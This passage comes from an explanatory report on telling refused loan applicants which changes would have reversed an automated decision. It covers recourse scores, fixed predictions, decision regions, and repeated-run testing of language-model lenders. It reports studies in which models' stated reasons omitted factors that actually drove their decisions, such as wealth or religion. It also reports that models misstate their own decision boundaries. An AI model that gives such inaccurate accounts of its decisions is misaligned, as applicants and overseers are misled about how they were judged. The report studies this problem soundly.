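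The score also depends on how far the lender lets a feature vary. If the invented applicant's income can rise in steps of €1,000 to at most €45,000, 9 of the 14 possible raises get her the loan, a score of 0.64. With a limit of €60,000, 24 of 29 do, a score of 0.83. Cheon and colleagues mention a billion as a loose upper bound for income, which would raise her score to almost 1. None of these limits changes the €37,000 edge of her income range.

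They also describe a score that uses only indisputable constraints as an upper bound on the true one, but their own example contradicts this. If the 24-year-old can afford to pay off only one loan, the only reachable change succeeds and the score rises from 2/3 to 1. A score of zero does stay zero, because if no change works under loose constraints, none will work under stricter ones.

### When no single change is enough

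If every feature scores zero, either the person needs to change several features together, or she has a *fixed prediction*, an outcome that no feasible change would alter.

Cheon and colleagues measured how common these cases are in three public lending datasets. They first made every feature discrete, so that a computer could check every reachable input, and applied only constraints that hold for everyone. One dataset, from the credit-scoring company FICO, covers 5,842 people and 43 features. Another, Give Me Credit, covers about 120,000 people. The models were logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much like the invented lender's formula, and random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Each percentage in the table is a share of the people the model refused.

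| Data and model | Fixed prediction | One change is enough | Two or more changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 |
| FICO, random forest | 31.3 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| FICO, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 |
| Give Me Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 |
| Give Me Credit, random forest | 0.2 | 93.2 | 6.6 |
| Give Me Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 |

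On the FICO data, a set of single-feature ranges would therefore have shown most refused people only refusals. The share of people with fixed predictions also depends heavily on the model. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost more than doubled that share on the FICO data, while a random forest left almost nobody with a fixed prediction on Give Me Credit. Because the reachable sets don't depend on the model, a lender can compute them once and use them to compare several models before picking one.

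The true share of people without recourse is probably higher than these figures, at least for these versions of the data, because many people face personal limits that the constraints don't cover.

The same experiment tested the lists of reasons that lenders produce with SHAP and LIME. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations included no feature that could have reversed the decision by itself. Much of this was unavoidable, because 59.0% of refused people could not have gained approval by changing any single feature. For the other 41.0%, SHAP explanations included at least one feature that could have reversed the decision in a little over half of cases, and LIME explanations did so in about a fifth. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's figure to nearly three-quarters.

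The reasons on these lists may still be the true ones, but they make poor advice.

A fixed prediction can come from an accurate model. Cheon and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no features, whether someone is at least 60 and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. Among younger people with large savings, 30 of 40 repay, so the most accurate model approves them. Among older people, 10 of the 30 without large savings repay, as do 10 of the 40 with them, so the model refuses both groups. Saving more therefore cannot change an older applicant's refusal, even though 20 of the 70 older people would have repaid.

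Cheon and colleagues suggest that a lender might withhold the usual explanation from people with fixed predictions and alert the model's developers or a regulator instead. The alert is a good idea, but withholding the explanation seems wrong. It is hard to reconcile with a legal right to an explanation, and these people have the most to gain from contesting the decision. The lender could tell an applicant, "Nothing you could have changed would have altered this result," which is an outcome range that covers the whole reachable set. She would then know that saving money would not have helped, and she would have a reason to ask about age discrimination.

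### Ranges with gaps

To see what happens with continuous features, Cheon and colleagues used the Give Me Credit dataset again and left those features as they were. They trained an XGBoost model and tested 500 random feasible values per feature for each of the 23,459 people it refused.

One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not between those two ranges. If they had received only a single counterfactual at 66% and had cut their use further, to 55%, the model would have refused them again. Another person had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get the loan by changing only their income if they earned at least 581 less. A notice that only named income as a reason would have suggested that they needed to earn more.

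Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations named even one feature that could reverse the decision, keep it reversed past a threshold, and do so when changed in the direction people would expect. No explanation named only such features.

Gaps also determine how a lender has to compute a range. Suppose it wants to know the applicant's outcomes for incomes from €20,000 to €60,000 in steps of €100. If it knows that more income never hurts, it can test the middle value, discard the half that can't contain the edge, and repeat until it finds the edge in about nine tests. Otherwise, it has to test all 401 values. If the model has gaps, the nine tests would still return an edge, but the range would be false.

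Random testing takes less computation than testing every possibility, but it leaves some uncertainty. If 500 random changes all fail, the lender can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the possible changes would succeed. Similarly, if 500 random incomes between €37,000 and €60,000 all lead to approval, there could still be a band of refusals about €200 wide within that range. A lender that relies on samples should therefore say that it found no exceptions rather than promise that there are none.

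A *semifactual* is an "even if" statement, such as "even with €36,000 you would have been refused". Here, it describes the refused part of the range. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* notes that researchers have paid semifactuals far less attention than counterfactuals and have not agreed on a definition. Under one definition, a semifactual is the largest change that leaves the outcome the same. An outcome range needs both semifactuals and counterfactuals, because the applicant has to know where refusal ends and where approval begins.

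### Regions where every input succeeds

A *region-based counterfactual* replaces the single approved input with a range of values for each feature. Every input within those ranges gets the desired outcome. For the invented applicant, one such region is an income of €37,000 or more, savings of €2,000 or more, two or fewer open loans, and at least 14 months in the job. The 24-year-old in the worked example has a simpler region, which is a guarantor and at most three loans.

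People can use a region to spot side effects without a causal model. For example, the applicant can see that a new job would take her out of the region, and the lender could add a second region for people who have just changed jobs.

How a lender can guarantee a region depends on the model. For a points formula, the lender only needs to check the region's worst corner, which here is an applicant with €37,000, €2,000 in savings, two loans and 14 months. That applicant scores exactly 40, and everyone else in the region scores at least as much.

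A single decision tree provides regions directly. Each path through the tree is a series of tests such as "savings above 100?", and everyone who follows the same path reaches the same leaf and gets the same outcome. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues use the tests on the path to an approving leaf as the limits of the region. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only that leaf. In one of their examples, a tree predicts a high income for someone if she gets a master's degree, but no higher degree, and works at least 32 hours a week. A doctorate would put her in a different leaf, where the guarantee does not apply.

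The range is harder to compute for a forest of trees, because the forest decides by majority vote. Suppose one tree approves incomes from €35,000 up, another approves €36,000 to €50,000, and a third approves €45,000 and up. The first two trees approve an applicant at €40,000, and both approve every income from €36,000 to €50,000, so the forest approves that whole interval whatever the third tree does. The full range extends further, because the first and third trees form a majority above €50,000. To find it, the lender has to combine the intervals from different majorities, and a forest of hundreds of trees can have an enormous number of majorities.

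*Random Forest Explainability Using Counterfactual Sets* (Fernández and colleagues, 2020) and *FACET* (VanNostrand, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) present region methods for tree ensembles. VanNostrand and colleagues later tested regions with lay readers.

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves that define the region directly. Guaranteeing the region requires a mathematical proof that it contains no refused input, which sampling cannot provide. Anchors, the value ranges around a person's own input, have a similar weakness if they allow exceptions, because an anchor that is right for 95% of inputs may be wrong for the one the applicant reaches.

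### Stability and monotonicity

Günther and colleagues argue that people infer more from a counterfactual than it contains. Their example is a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that $14,000 would have got her a loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a larger balance would not hurt her application and that $14,000 will still be enough when she is two years older. She might also assume that similar people would get the same advice.

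Let t be the approval threshold, x₀ her input and x_C the counterfactual. The paper turns each of these beliefs into a condition that the lender can check:

- **Monotonicity:** raising feature j further never loses the approval. For every input x in the stated set, f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for all λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ is a step in feature j alone.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** there is a box around x_C in which f(x) ≥ t everywhere.
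- **Stability around the input:** there is a box around x₀ in which everyone is refused and the same change, x_C − x₀, would get each of them approved.

Stability conflicts with minimality, because the minimal counterfactual lies on the decision boundary and has no stable box around it. An income of €37,000 gives the invented applicant exactly 40 points, so the lender will refuse her if her savings fall by one euro. An income of €40,000 has a stable box around it, and would still be enough if her income turned out to be €38,500, her savings fell to €1,500 and the lender counted only 13 months in the job. The larger figure is better advice, provided that the notice does not present it as the minimum.

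The paper then proves that a counterfactual without either kind of stability is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function. Informativeness depends, as before, on how well the remaining functions can fit random labels. The 2025 paper measures this by their *Rademacher complexity*. For n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ with random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, the complexity of a set of functions F is the average score of its best member:

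Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

An informative explanation leaves a set of functions with a strictly lower Rₙ than the outcome alone does.

Suppose a continuous function agrees with the applicant's refusal and matches the random labels as well as possible. One can adjust it to approve x_C too without changing its value at any of the random inputs, because a continuous function can pass through any finite number of points. Learning that the model approves x_C therefore doesn't reduce how well the remaining functions can match random labels. Learning that it approves a whole box does, because there is some chance that all n random inputs fall inside the box with the label "refuse", and no function that approves the whole box can match those labels.

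Monotonicity alone does not help, because it adds a line running from x_C in one direction, and random inputs almost never fall exactly on a line. An income range with everything else fixed is also a line, so it has the same problem. If the lender adds some leeway for savings, loans and time in the job, the line becomes a box and the outcome range becomes informative.

The theorem is more about what the reader learns than about the model. Any continuous model that approves x_C by some margin also approves a small neighbourhood around it, but a reader who doesn't know the size of that neighbourhood cannot use it. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the box, so even a box one cent wide would count as informative. Günther and colleagues accept that most people would find such a box useless, which is why they want the notice to state the size.

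Strong counterfactuals remain an exception. They are informative without a stable box, but they give the applicant no margin for error.

### What the computation costs

Whether a lender can find the nearest approved input in a reasonable time depends on the model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* collects the known results. For linear classifiers, single decision trees and *monotonic* models, in which increasing a feature can move the outcome in only one direction, the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which is usually manageable. For standard neural networks and tree ensembles, the problem is *NP-hard*. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

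Finding the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier is easy, but it becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must also be plausible, as measured by a neural network. Proving that a region has no exceptions involves the same hard problem, because it requires determining whether any input within a given distance changes the outcome.

Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard in the worst case. The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum for Wachter and colleagues' objective. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, additive tree models and models that copy the outcomes of the most similar past cases.

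These results have limited bearing on lenders because they concern worst cases with yes-or-no features and searches in which any number of features can change at once. The question remains largely open for continuous features. A lender that varies only income needs 401 tests, even if it knows nothing about the model. Varying four features together, with about 400 values each, would take more than 25 billion tests.

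A lender can also avoid much of the difficulty through its choice of model. If raising a feature such as income can never hurt an applicant, the range for that feature has one edge, which nine tests will find, and no gaps that could mislead her. Cheon and colleagues note that a lender could use logistic regression instead of XGBoost, but they do not report how much accuracy it would lose.

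## Measuring the range when a language model decides

A lender can compute the range for a points formula or a decision tree by checking one input after another. This is harder with a language model that reads an application letter, because the letter has no fixed list of features and the model may give different answers to the same letter on different runs. The lender therefore has to measure the range by changing the letter, running the model again and counting the results.

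### The procedure

Suppose the lender replaces its points formula with a prompt that contains its lending policy and the applicant's letter. It could measure her range in six steps:

1. Freeze the prompt, the model version and the settings, including the rule that turns the model's text into a decision.
2. Choose which facts to vary and which values to test.
3. Write a changed letter for each value and check that nothing else in it has changed.
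4. Run each letter many times, always in a fresh context with no memory of earlier runs.
5. Report the approval rate for each letter, with an interval that shows the sampling error.
6. Repeat the test with reworded prompts to see how much the range depends on the lender's phrasing.

The lender should include the original letter in the test, because the applicant was refused after a single run and the next run might have approved her.

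Models don't always answer in the expected form, so the rule for reading their answers matters. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) tested loan decisions with a similar procedure, but discarded any answer that wasn't a valid label and asked again. If a lender's real system treats an unreadable answer as a refusal, its test has to do the same.

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same letter. Kunievsky and Evans warn that this consistency may only hide the model's uncertainty. The model might approve a borderline letter every time and refuse a trivially different one every time. Lenders may not be able to set the temperature. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, ran five commercial models through interfaces that offered no control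 over it.

### Twenty runs of each letter

The applicant's letter mentions €2,000 in savings. The lender writes three more versions with higher savings and runs each of the four letters through the model 20 times.

| Savings in the letter | Approvals in 20 runs | Approval rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 (now) | 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| €4,000 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| €6,000 | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
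| €8,000 | 19 | 95% | 76% to 99% |

These are *Wilson intervals*. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For 19 approvals in 20 runs, its upper limit would be 105%.

Nine of the 20 runs refused the letter with savings of €6,000, and the true approval rate could be as low as 34%. If the lender went by the majority of runs and told the applicant that €6,000 is enough, she could save another €4,000 and still be more likely than not to get a refusal. The range therefore needs a middle band: "With savings of €4,000 or less, we would usually refuse. With €8,000, we would usually approve. In between, it could go either way."

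The width of this band depends on what "usually" means, so the lender should decide that before it sees the results. In the wording above, it means that the whole interval lies on one side of 50%. If the lender required the interval to lie entirely below 25% or above 75%, €4,000 would fall in the middle band too. The band also covers €7,000, which the lender hasn't tested.

More runs would narrow the intervals but might not remove the band. If the lender ran the €6,000 letter 2,000 times and got 1,100 approvals, the interval would be 53% to 57%. The lender would know the rate precisely, but the applicant would still face close to an even chance of refusal. The lender also needs many runs to support a strong promise. Getting 20 approvals in 20 runs puts the lower limit at only 84%, and raising that limit to 95% takes 73 approvals in a row.

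A lender can narrow the band by running every application five times and following the majority. An approval rate of 15% per run would become about 3%, and 95% would become more than 99%. A rate of 55% would rise only to 59%, so the band would not disappear. The lender would have to use the majority rule for real decisions as well as in the test.

### The cost, and what cheap tests miss

If the lender tests five values for each of four facts, including the applicant's own, it needs 17 letters to vary one fact at a time, or 340 runs at 20 runs per letter. Testing every combination would take 625 letters and 12,500 runs. Using five prompts instead of one would multiply both run counts by five.

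For comparison, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) say in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* that SHAP and LIME need 100 to 1,000 model calls per decision. They work at American Express and consider this too many to be practical. A lender might still accept 340 runs for someone who asks why it refused her a loan, but probably not for every application.

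The lender could also get more information from each run by asking for a score instead of a yes or no. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs, using six ways of asking for a judgment. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. But the lender could use scores this way only if it also made its real decisions by comparing a score with a threshold.

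The 95% interval for each of the 17 letters has about a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so if the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one interval does. The lender can compensate by using wider intervals, but this also widens the middle band.

A more serious problem is that varying one fact at a time misses combinations, just as the single-feature ranges did on the FICO data. Under the old points formula, the applicant had 34 points and needed 40. A raise of €3,000 alone would have brought her to 37, and €2,000 more in savings alone would have brought her to 38, but both together would have brought her to 41.

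Arunkumar V shows that benefit denials can often have more than one independent reason. He turned the US rules for food assistance into a small program and listed every combination of facts that it denies. Of the 3,108 denials, 2,176 had at least two independent reasons, and fixing one of them still left the person denied 96% of the time. In public housing, for example, a family might be over the asset limit and also own a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. These figures count possible cases, not real applicants, and the decisions come from fixed rules. But the same problem should arise when a language model follows a policy with several independent conditions.

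As a compromise, the lender can test every single change and every pair of changes, which takes 113 letters, or 2,260 runs. At a minimum, it should rerun the decision with exactly the changes its notice suggests. Arunkumar V did this for three open models after asking them to tell people what to change. Following their advice led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases.

### Measuring the effect of a fact

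In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used repeated queries to find out which facts influence a model's answers. They took 30 questions that tend to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the facts in each question, which the paper calls *concepts*, and wrote versions with one concept removed. For the bias questions, it also wrote versions with a concept replaced, usually by swapping details between the two people in the question. This produced 268 edited bias questions and 314 edited medical ones. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered every version 50 times.

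They measure a concept's effect by how much the edit changes the distribution of answers. If P(y) is the share of answer y for the original question and P′(y) its share for the edited one, the effect of one edit is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y)/P(y)), summed over all possible answers y

and the effect of a concept is the average over its edits. An effect of zero means that the answers stayed the same.

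One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 and their tasks 0.03, but its explanations always cited the tasks and never the wealth. The correlation between the measured effects and the reasons the models gave ranged across models from 0.56 to 0.75 on the bias questions and from 0.30 to 0.50 on the medical questions. The uncertainty was large, with a 90% interval of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude on the medical questions.

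This measure does not show whether a change raises or lowers the applicant's approval rate, so it cannot replace approval rates in a notice. Changes from 5% to 95% and from 95% to 5% both score 2.65.

Matton and colleagues also found that estimates from small samples are noisy, so they used a statistical model that pools data across questions and assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. A lender could likewise pool data across applicants to reduce the number of runs. But an applicant's range would then partly reflect how the model treats other people, which makes it a doubtful basis for explaining her own refusal.

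*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately measured averages. The researchers tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 resumes and 1,500 university applications. For each suspected influence, a language model wrote two versions of every application, and the tested model decided on each version once. The researchers counted the pairs with different decisions and checked whether significantly more of them favored one version than the other. They stopped early when a result was already clear, which reduced the number of calls by about a third.

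In the loan test, one sentence about religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

A test on one applicant could easily miss an effect this small. If her approval rate were near 50%, the lender would need almost 3,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 points. Twenty runs can reveal a large effect of savings but can't rule out a small effect of religion. To check for discrimination, the lender should test many applicants, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

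### What counts as nearby in a letter

One can change a letter's facts, wording or order. These changes need different treatment because only a change of fact should affect the decision.

Changing a fact in an applicant's letter often means changing other wording too. If the lender changes "I have only €2,000 put aside" to "I have only €6,000 put aside", the word "only" makes less sense. The letter may also contradict itself if another sentence says that the applicant couldn't cover two months' rent. The lender has to decide whether such sentences are part of the fact. They probably are, because a real applicant with €6,000 wouldn't have written them.

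Single words are usually too small a unit to change. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient with "intense pain in the neck". Deleting only "neck" or only "in" makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the paper's software removes or replaces whole phrases.

Some edits should not change the outcome. In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues automatically replace unimportant words with their opposites and keep the versions that get the same prediction. They succeeded for up to 95% of texts with some older text classifiers. In a loan notice, a lender might use this method to assure an applicant that their race made no difference to the decision. Many applicants would welcome that assurance, but the lender would need a great many runs to justify it. Word swaps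 can also go wrong, as in one of the paper's examples, where children who "listened to jazz all day" end up listening to it "all month".

Order can matter too, especially if the model compares people. Roy and colleagues found that the order of two resumes significantly changed which one the model picked. A rejected job applicant's range would therefore depend on her rivals and on whose resume came first. An employer should hold the rivals fixed and test both orders.

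Edits often change more than intended. In one medical question, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o remove an ultrasound result. It wrote that "the findings are unknown", which is different information from no ultrasound at all. Tan and colleagues told models to replace only the marked words in a review, but the models occasionally changed other words. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model screen out edits that altered more than the target, but some odd combinations remained.

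### Templates, model-written edits and real neighbours

A lender can obtain the changed letters in three ways.

| Method | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Put each value into a fixed template | Nothing else changes | The template may read quite unlike the applicant's own letter |
| Have a language model edit her letter | Keeps her style and can adjust related sentences | May change other things too |
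| Find a real letter from a similar person with a different value | The text is natural and consistent | The other person differs in further ways |

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compared the last two. They created synthetic texts for three tasks, including CV screening, and specified how the facts in each text influence one another. In the CVs, for example, gender affects education and work experience. When they changed one fact, they also updated every fact that depended on it. GPT-4o then wrote a new text with the same narrative structure and background details about the author. They used the change in a model's prediction between the original text and the new one as the correct answer.

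Estimating this change from a language model's edits gave an average error of 0.55, where zero is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the best way of finding similar texts. On an earlier benchmark of short restaurant reviews, edits by a language model gave the smaller error. Toker and colleagues suggest that this is because people wrote the edits in that benchmark, and a language model can imitate a human editor well on short, simple texts.

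This doesn't mean a lender should use other people's letters. The experiment's correct answers include knock-on changes, which an "everything else unchanged" range is meant to exclude. The best matching method also needed a separate model, trained to predict the outcome, to judge which texts were similar.

To vary a figure such as savings, the safest method is probably to use the applicant's own letter as the template. The lender replaces the number, adjusts any sentence that depends on it, and compares the two letters word by word before running them through the model.

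### Rewording the prompt or the letter

The prompt is part of the decision function, so rewording it creates a different function. The lender should calculate the applicant's range from the prompt that decided her case and not average it with ranges from other prompts. Reworded prompts are useful for checking how sensitive the range is to wording. If replacing "evaluate" with "assess" moves the edge of the range from €6,000 to €9,000, her range is still accurate, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of words.

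The loan experiment by Kunievsky and Evans measures how much such choices matter. They invented 12 applicants and wrote a prompt for a "conservative loan underwriter". To get ten wordings of it, they had a model translate the prompt through several languages and back into English. Five open models from the Llama and Gemma families decided on every combination 25 times, which gave 3,000 decisions per model. They split the uncertainty in the decision v into parts due to the applicant a, the wording w and chance:

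H(v) = I(a; v) + I(w; v | a) + H(v | a, w)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the part of it that knowing the applicant or the wording removes. Suppose a model approves a particular applicant in half of all runs, which is one bit of uncertainty. The whole bit is due to chance if every wording leads to approval half the time, and to wording if half the wordings always lead to approval and the others never do. These cases cannot be distinguished by the overall approval rate alone, because it is the same in both.

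Decisions by the two smaller Llama models depended largely on chance, while those by the two Gemma models depended mainly on the applicant. The largest Llama model's decisions also depended strongly on the applicant, but some wordings systematically tilted them.

A refused applicant who reapplies will probably write a new letter, so her range is of little use if it holds only for the old wording. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied the wording, structure and polish of resumes while keeping the candidates' qualifications the same. Llama-3.1-8B, which was best at identifying the stronger candidate, reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small models from 2024, so these rates are probably much higher than a lender would see with a current model.

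Other studies look more reassuring, but many report averages. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) finds that when people rephrased the prompt, one measure of validity fell by 0.06 on average and another rose by 0.07. Rephrasing by a language model made little difference, which suggests a lender should have people write some of its test prompts.

*Review Arcade* (2026), a study of language models that score scientific papers, found that repeated runs with the same prompt barely changed the models' overall error. But when four open models scored each paper three times, at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers. The individual changes largely cancelled out, so a stable overall error can hide changes in the decisions individual people receive.

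Current models may be much steadier than the older ones, though a lender still has to check the letters near its own boundary. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that changing the prompt shifted GPT-6 Luna's overall accuracy score by about 0.008, roughly as much as running the same prompt twice. In another experiment, one model's decision boundary stayed mostly stable across 50 prompts.

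A stable range also doesn't prove that a decision is good. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models on a table of gene data with known correct answers, and the models often gave nearly the same wrong answer on every run. A lender's model could refuse the applicant 20 times out of 20 because it misreads her job contract. The range would accurately reflect that mistake and might help her notice it.

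### After a model update

An update can move the boundary even if the new model is just as accurate. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy and measured how often a limited search could find a nearby change that flipped the prediction. On a dataset of handwritten digits, two models differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in the share of predictions flipped. For two equally accurate language models that classified film reviews, the share differed by 19 points. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a decision, could also change how easily predictions flipped.

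These were classifiers, not chat models, and the search changed their internal representations instead of the text. There is little direct evidence on how model updates affect loan, hiring or benefit decisions. A lender would still be rash to assume that a new version with the same test score has the same boundary.

A range should therefore include a date and a model version. After an update, the lender could first rerun only the letters on either side of the middle band, with €4,000 and €8,000 in savings, which takes 40 runs instead of all 340. If either result has clearly changed, the old range is out of date.

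### When a person or an agent makes the final decision

If a loan officer reads the model's recommendation and then decides, the decision function includes the officer. Suppose officers approve 90% of the applications that the model recommends approving and 20% of those it recommends refusing. The applicant's chance of approval would be about 24% with €2,000 in savings and 87% with €8,000, compared with 5% and 95% for the model alone. The true figures could differ, because the officers also read the letter and may respond directly to the savings.

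The lender cannot have an officer judge the same application 20 times without remembering the earlier decisions. It could give each version of the letter to different officers, mixed in with their ordinary work, but few lenders have enough officers to do this for every applicant. A more realistic notice would give the range for the model's recommendation, label it as such, and state how often officers depart from the recommendation. Officers also aren't an independent check on the model. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which biased recommendations from language models changed the decisions of people reviewing resumes.

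If the model is an *agent*, meaning that it can use tools, the lender has to change the fact everywhere the agent could find it. The agent might look up the applicant's bank balance, query a credit register and calculate her debt ratio before it decides. If the lender changes her savings to €6,000 in the letter but the bank lookup still returns €2,000, the agent may refuse her for suspected fraud, and the test would then measure the effect of the contradiction. The lender therefore has to run the agent against simulated tools. It also has to clear any notes the agent keeps between cases and make sure the test runs don't leave real credit checks on her record.

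Some agents only extract facts from the letter and pass them to a fixed set of rules. The lender can then compute the range exactly from the rules, and needs repeated runs only to measure how often the agent extracts the facts correctly.

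## Asking the model to state its own range

Measuring a range takes hundreds of runs. The lender could instead ask the model, in the same conversation in which it refused the applicant, how much she would have needed in savings. The model will answer immediately and usually with confidence, but its answer may be wrong.

A useful answer has to be both valid and close to minimal. In the lender's test runs, the model seldom approved the applicant's letter with savings of €4,000 and usually approved it with €8,000. Suppose the model now answers "€4,500". If she saved that much, she would probably be refused again, so the answer isn't valid. If it answers "€50,000", the answer is valid but far from minimal, and she learns almost nothing about where refusal ends.

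### Three tasks with a known boundary

Because minimality is hard to measure in free text, the experiments in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* used three prediction tasks small enough to test every possible input:

- **Income:** does an American of a given age and education earn more than $50,000? (1,920 combinations)
- **House prices:** does a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million? (1,600 combinations)
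- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level have it? (1,936 combinations)

The researchers wrote each combination as a short text and recorded the model's prediction for it, which gave them the model's complete decision boundary. They then asked the model to revise each text so that it would have predicted the opposite. They added no further conditions in one version of the request, and in another they asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it.

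*Validity* is the share of revised inputs that really get the opposite prediction in a fresh context. *Excess distance* measures how far a valid answer overshoots. If z is the original input, z′ the model's revision and z* the nearest input with the opposite prediction, then

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

Here d is *Gower's distance*, which averages how far each feature moves as a share of its full range. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old and would predict a high one from age 40. If it answers "56", it overshoots by 16 years out of a full range of 79. Education stays the same, so averaging over the two features gives an excess distance of about 0.10.

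### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

Seven models took part, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Without further conditions, their answers were usually valid but far larger than necessary. All of o3's answers were valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. An answer like this wouldn't tell the loan applicant how small a change would have been enough.

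When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. About 40% of o3's answers were valid, and these overshot by only 0.01 to 0.02. This excess distance makes o3 look more accurate than it was, because it leaves out invalid answers, and a tiny change works mainly for inputs already near the boundary. It also doesn't show how far the invalid answers fell short. For the applicant, a figure €100 too low would be a much smaller problem than one €3,000 too low.

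This table shows how often, in percent, each model found an exact minimum when asked for one.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

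Without the request for a minimum, the average was only 2.9%. More capable models did not do consistently better, and the best single result came from Gemma 2 27B, one of the weaker models in the group.

The pattern changed little when the researchers repeated the house-price test on Llama 3.3 70B with three other distance measures, including the MAD distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Every unconstrained answer was valid, but only 12% to 13% of the answers meant to be minimal were. Rewording each request twenty ways and raising the temperature also made little difference.

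### Why the models miss the boundary

Even a good answer might fail when someone tests it if the model's predictions, and so its decision boundary, change from run to run. To check, the researchers had o3 write 50 versions of the income prompt and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them at a temperature of 1. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed did so under all 50 versions. Most of the failures in this test therefore came from the model misjudging where its boundary was, though the test covered only one model on the simplest of the three tasks.

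Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the reasoning models' failures either. When asked which of four alternatives was closest to an input, the three reasoning models were right 98% to 100% of the time. The other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their failures.

The most plausible explanation is that the models did not try to predict their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before answering. The model compared distances correctly but often treated the decision boundary as belonging to another model that it couldn't examine. None of the traces explicitly considered what the model itself would predict for the revised input. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan that required such predictions. Validity rose only from 21% to 23%, and the self-predictions were often wrong.

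They suggest that ordinary training does not encourage this skill. It rewards a model for correct answers about the world, such as what houses cost, but not for correct predictions of its own answers in other conversations.

The tasks were much simpler than a loan application, which makes the failures more worrying. But a lender's model might have one advantage if its prompt contains a written policy with a savings threshold, because it can read the threshold there. The house-price prompt included no such boundary.

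### Decisions about people

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran a similar test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their six datasets resemble the decisions this report covers. *DiscrimEval* contains 70 invented yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. *FolkTexts* contains descriptions of people from the US census, and the task is to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000.

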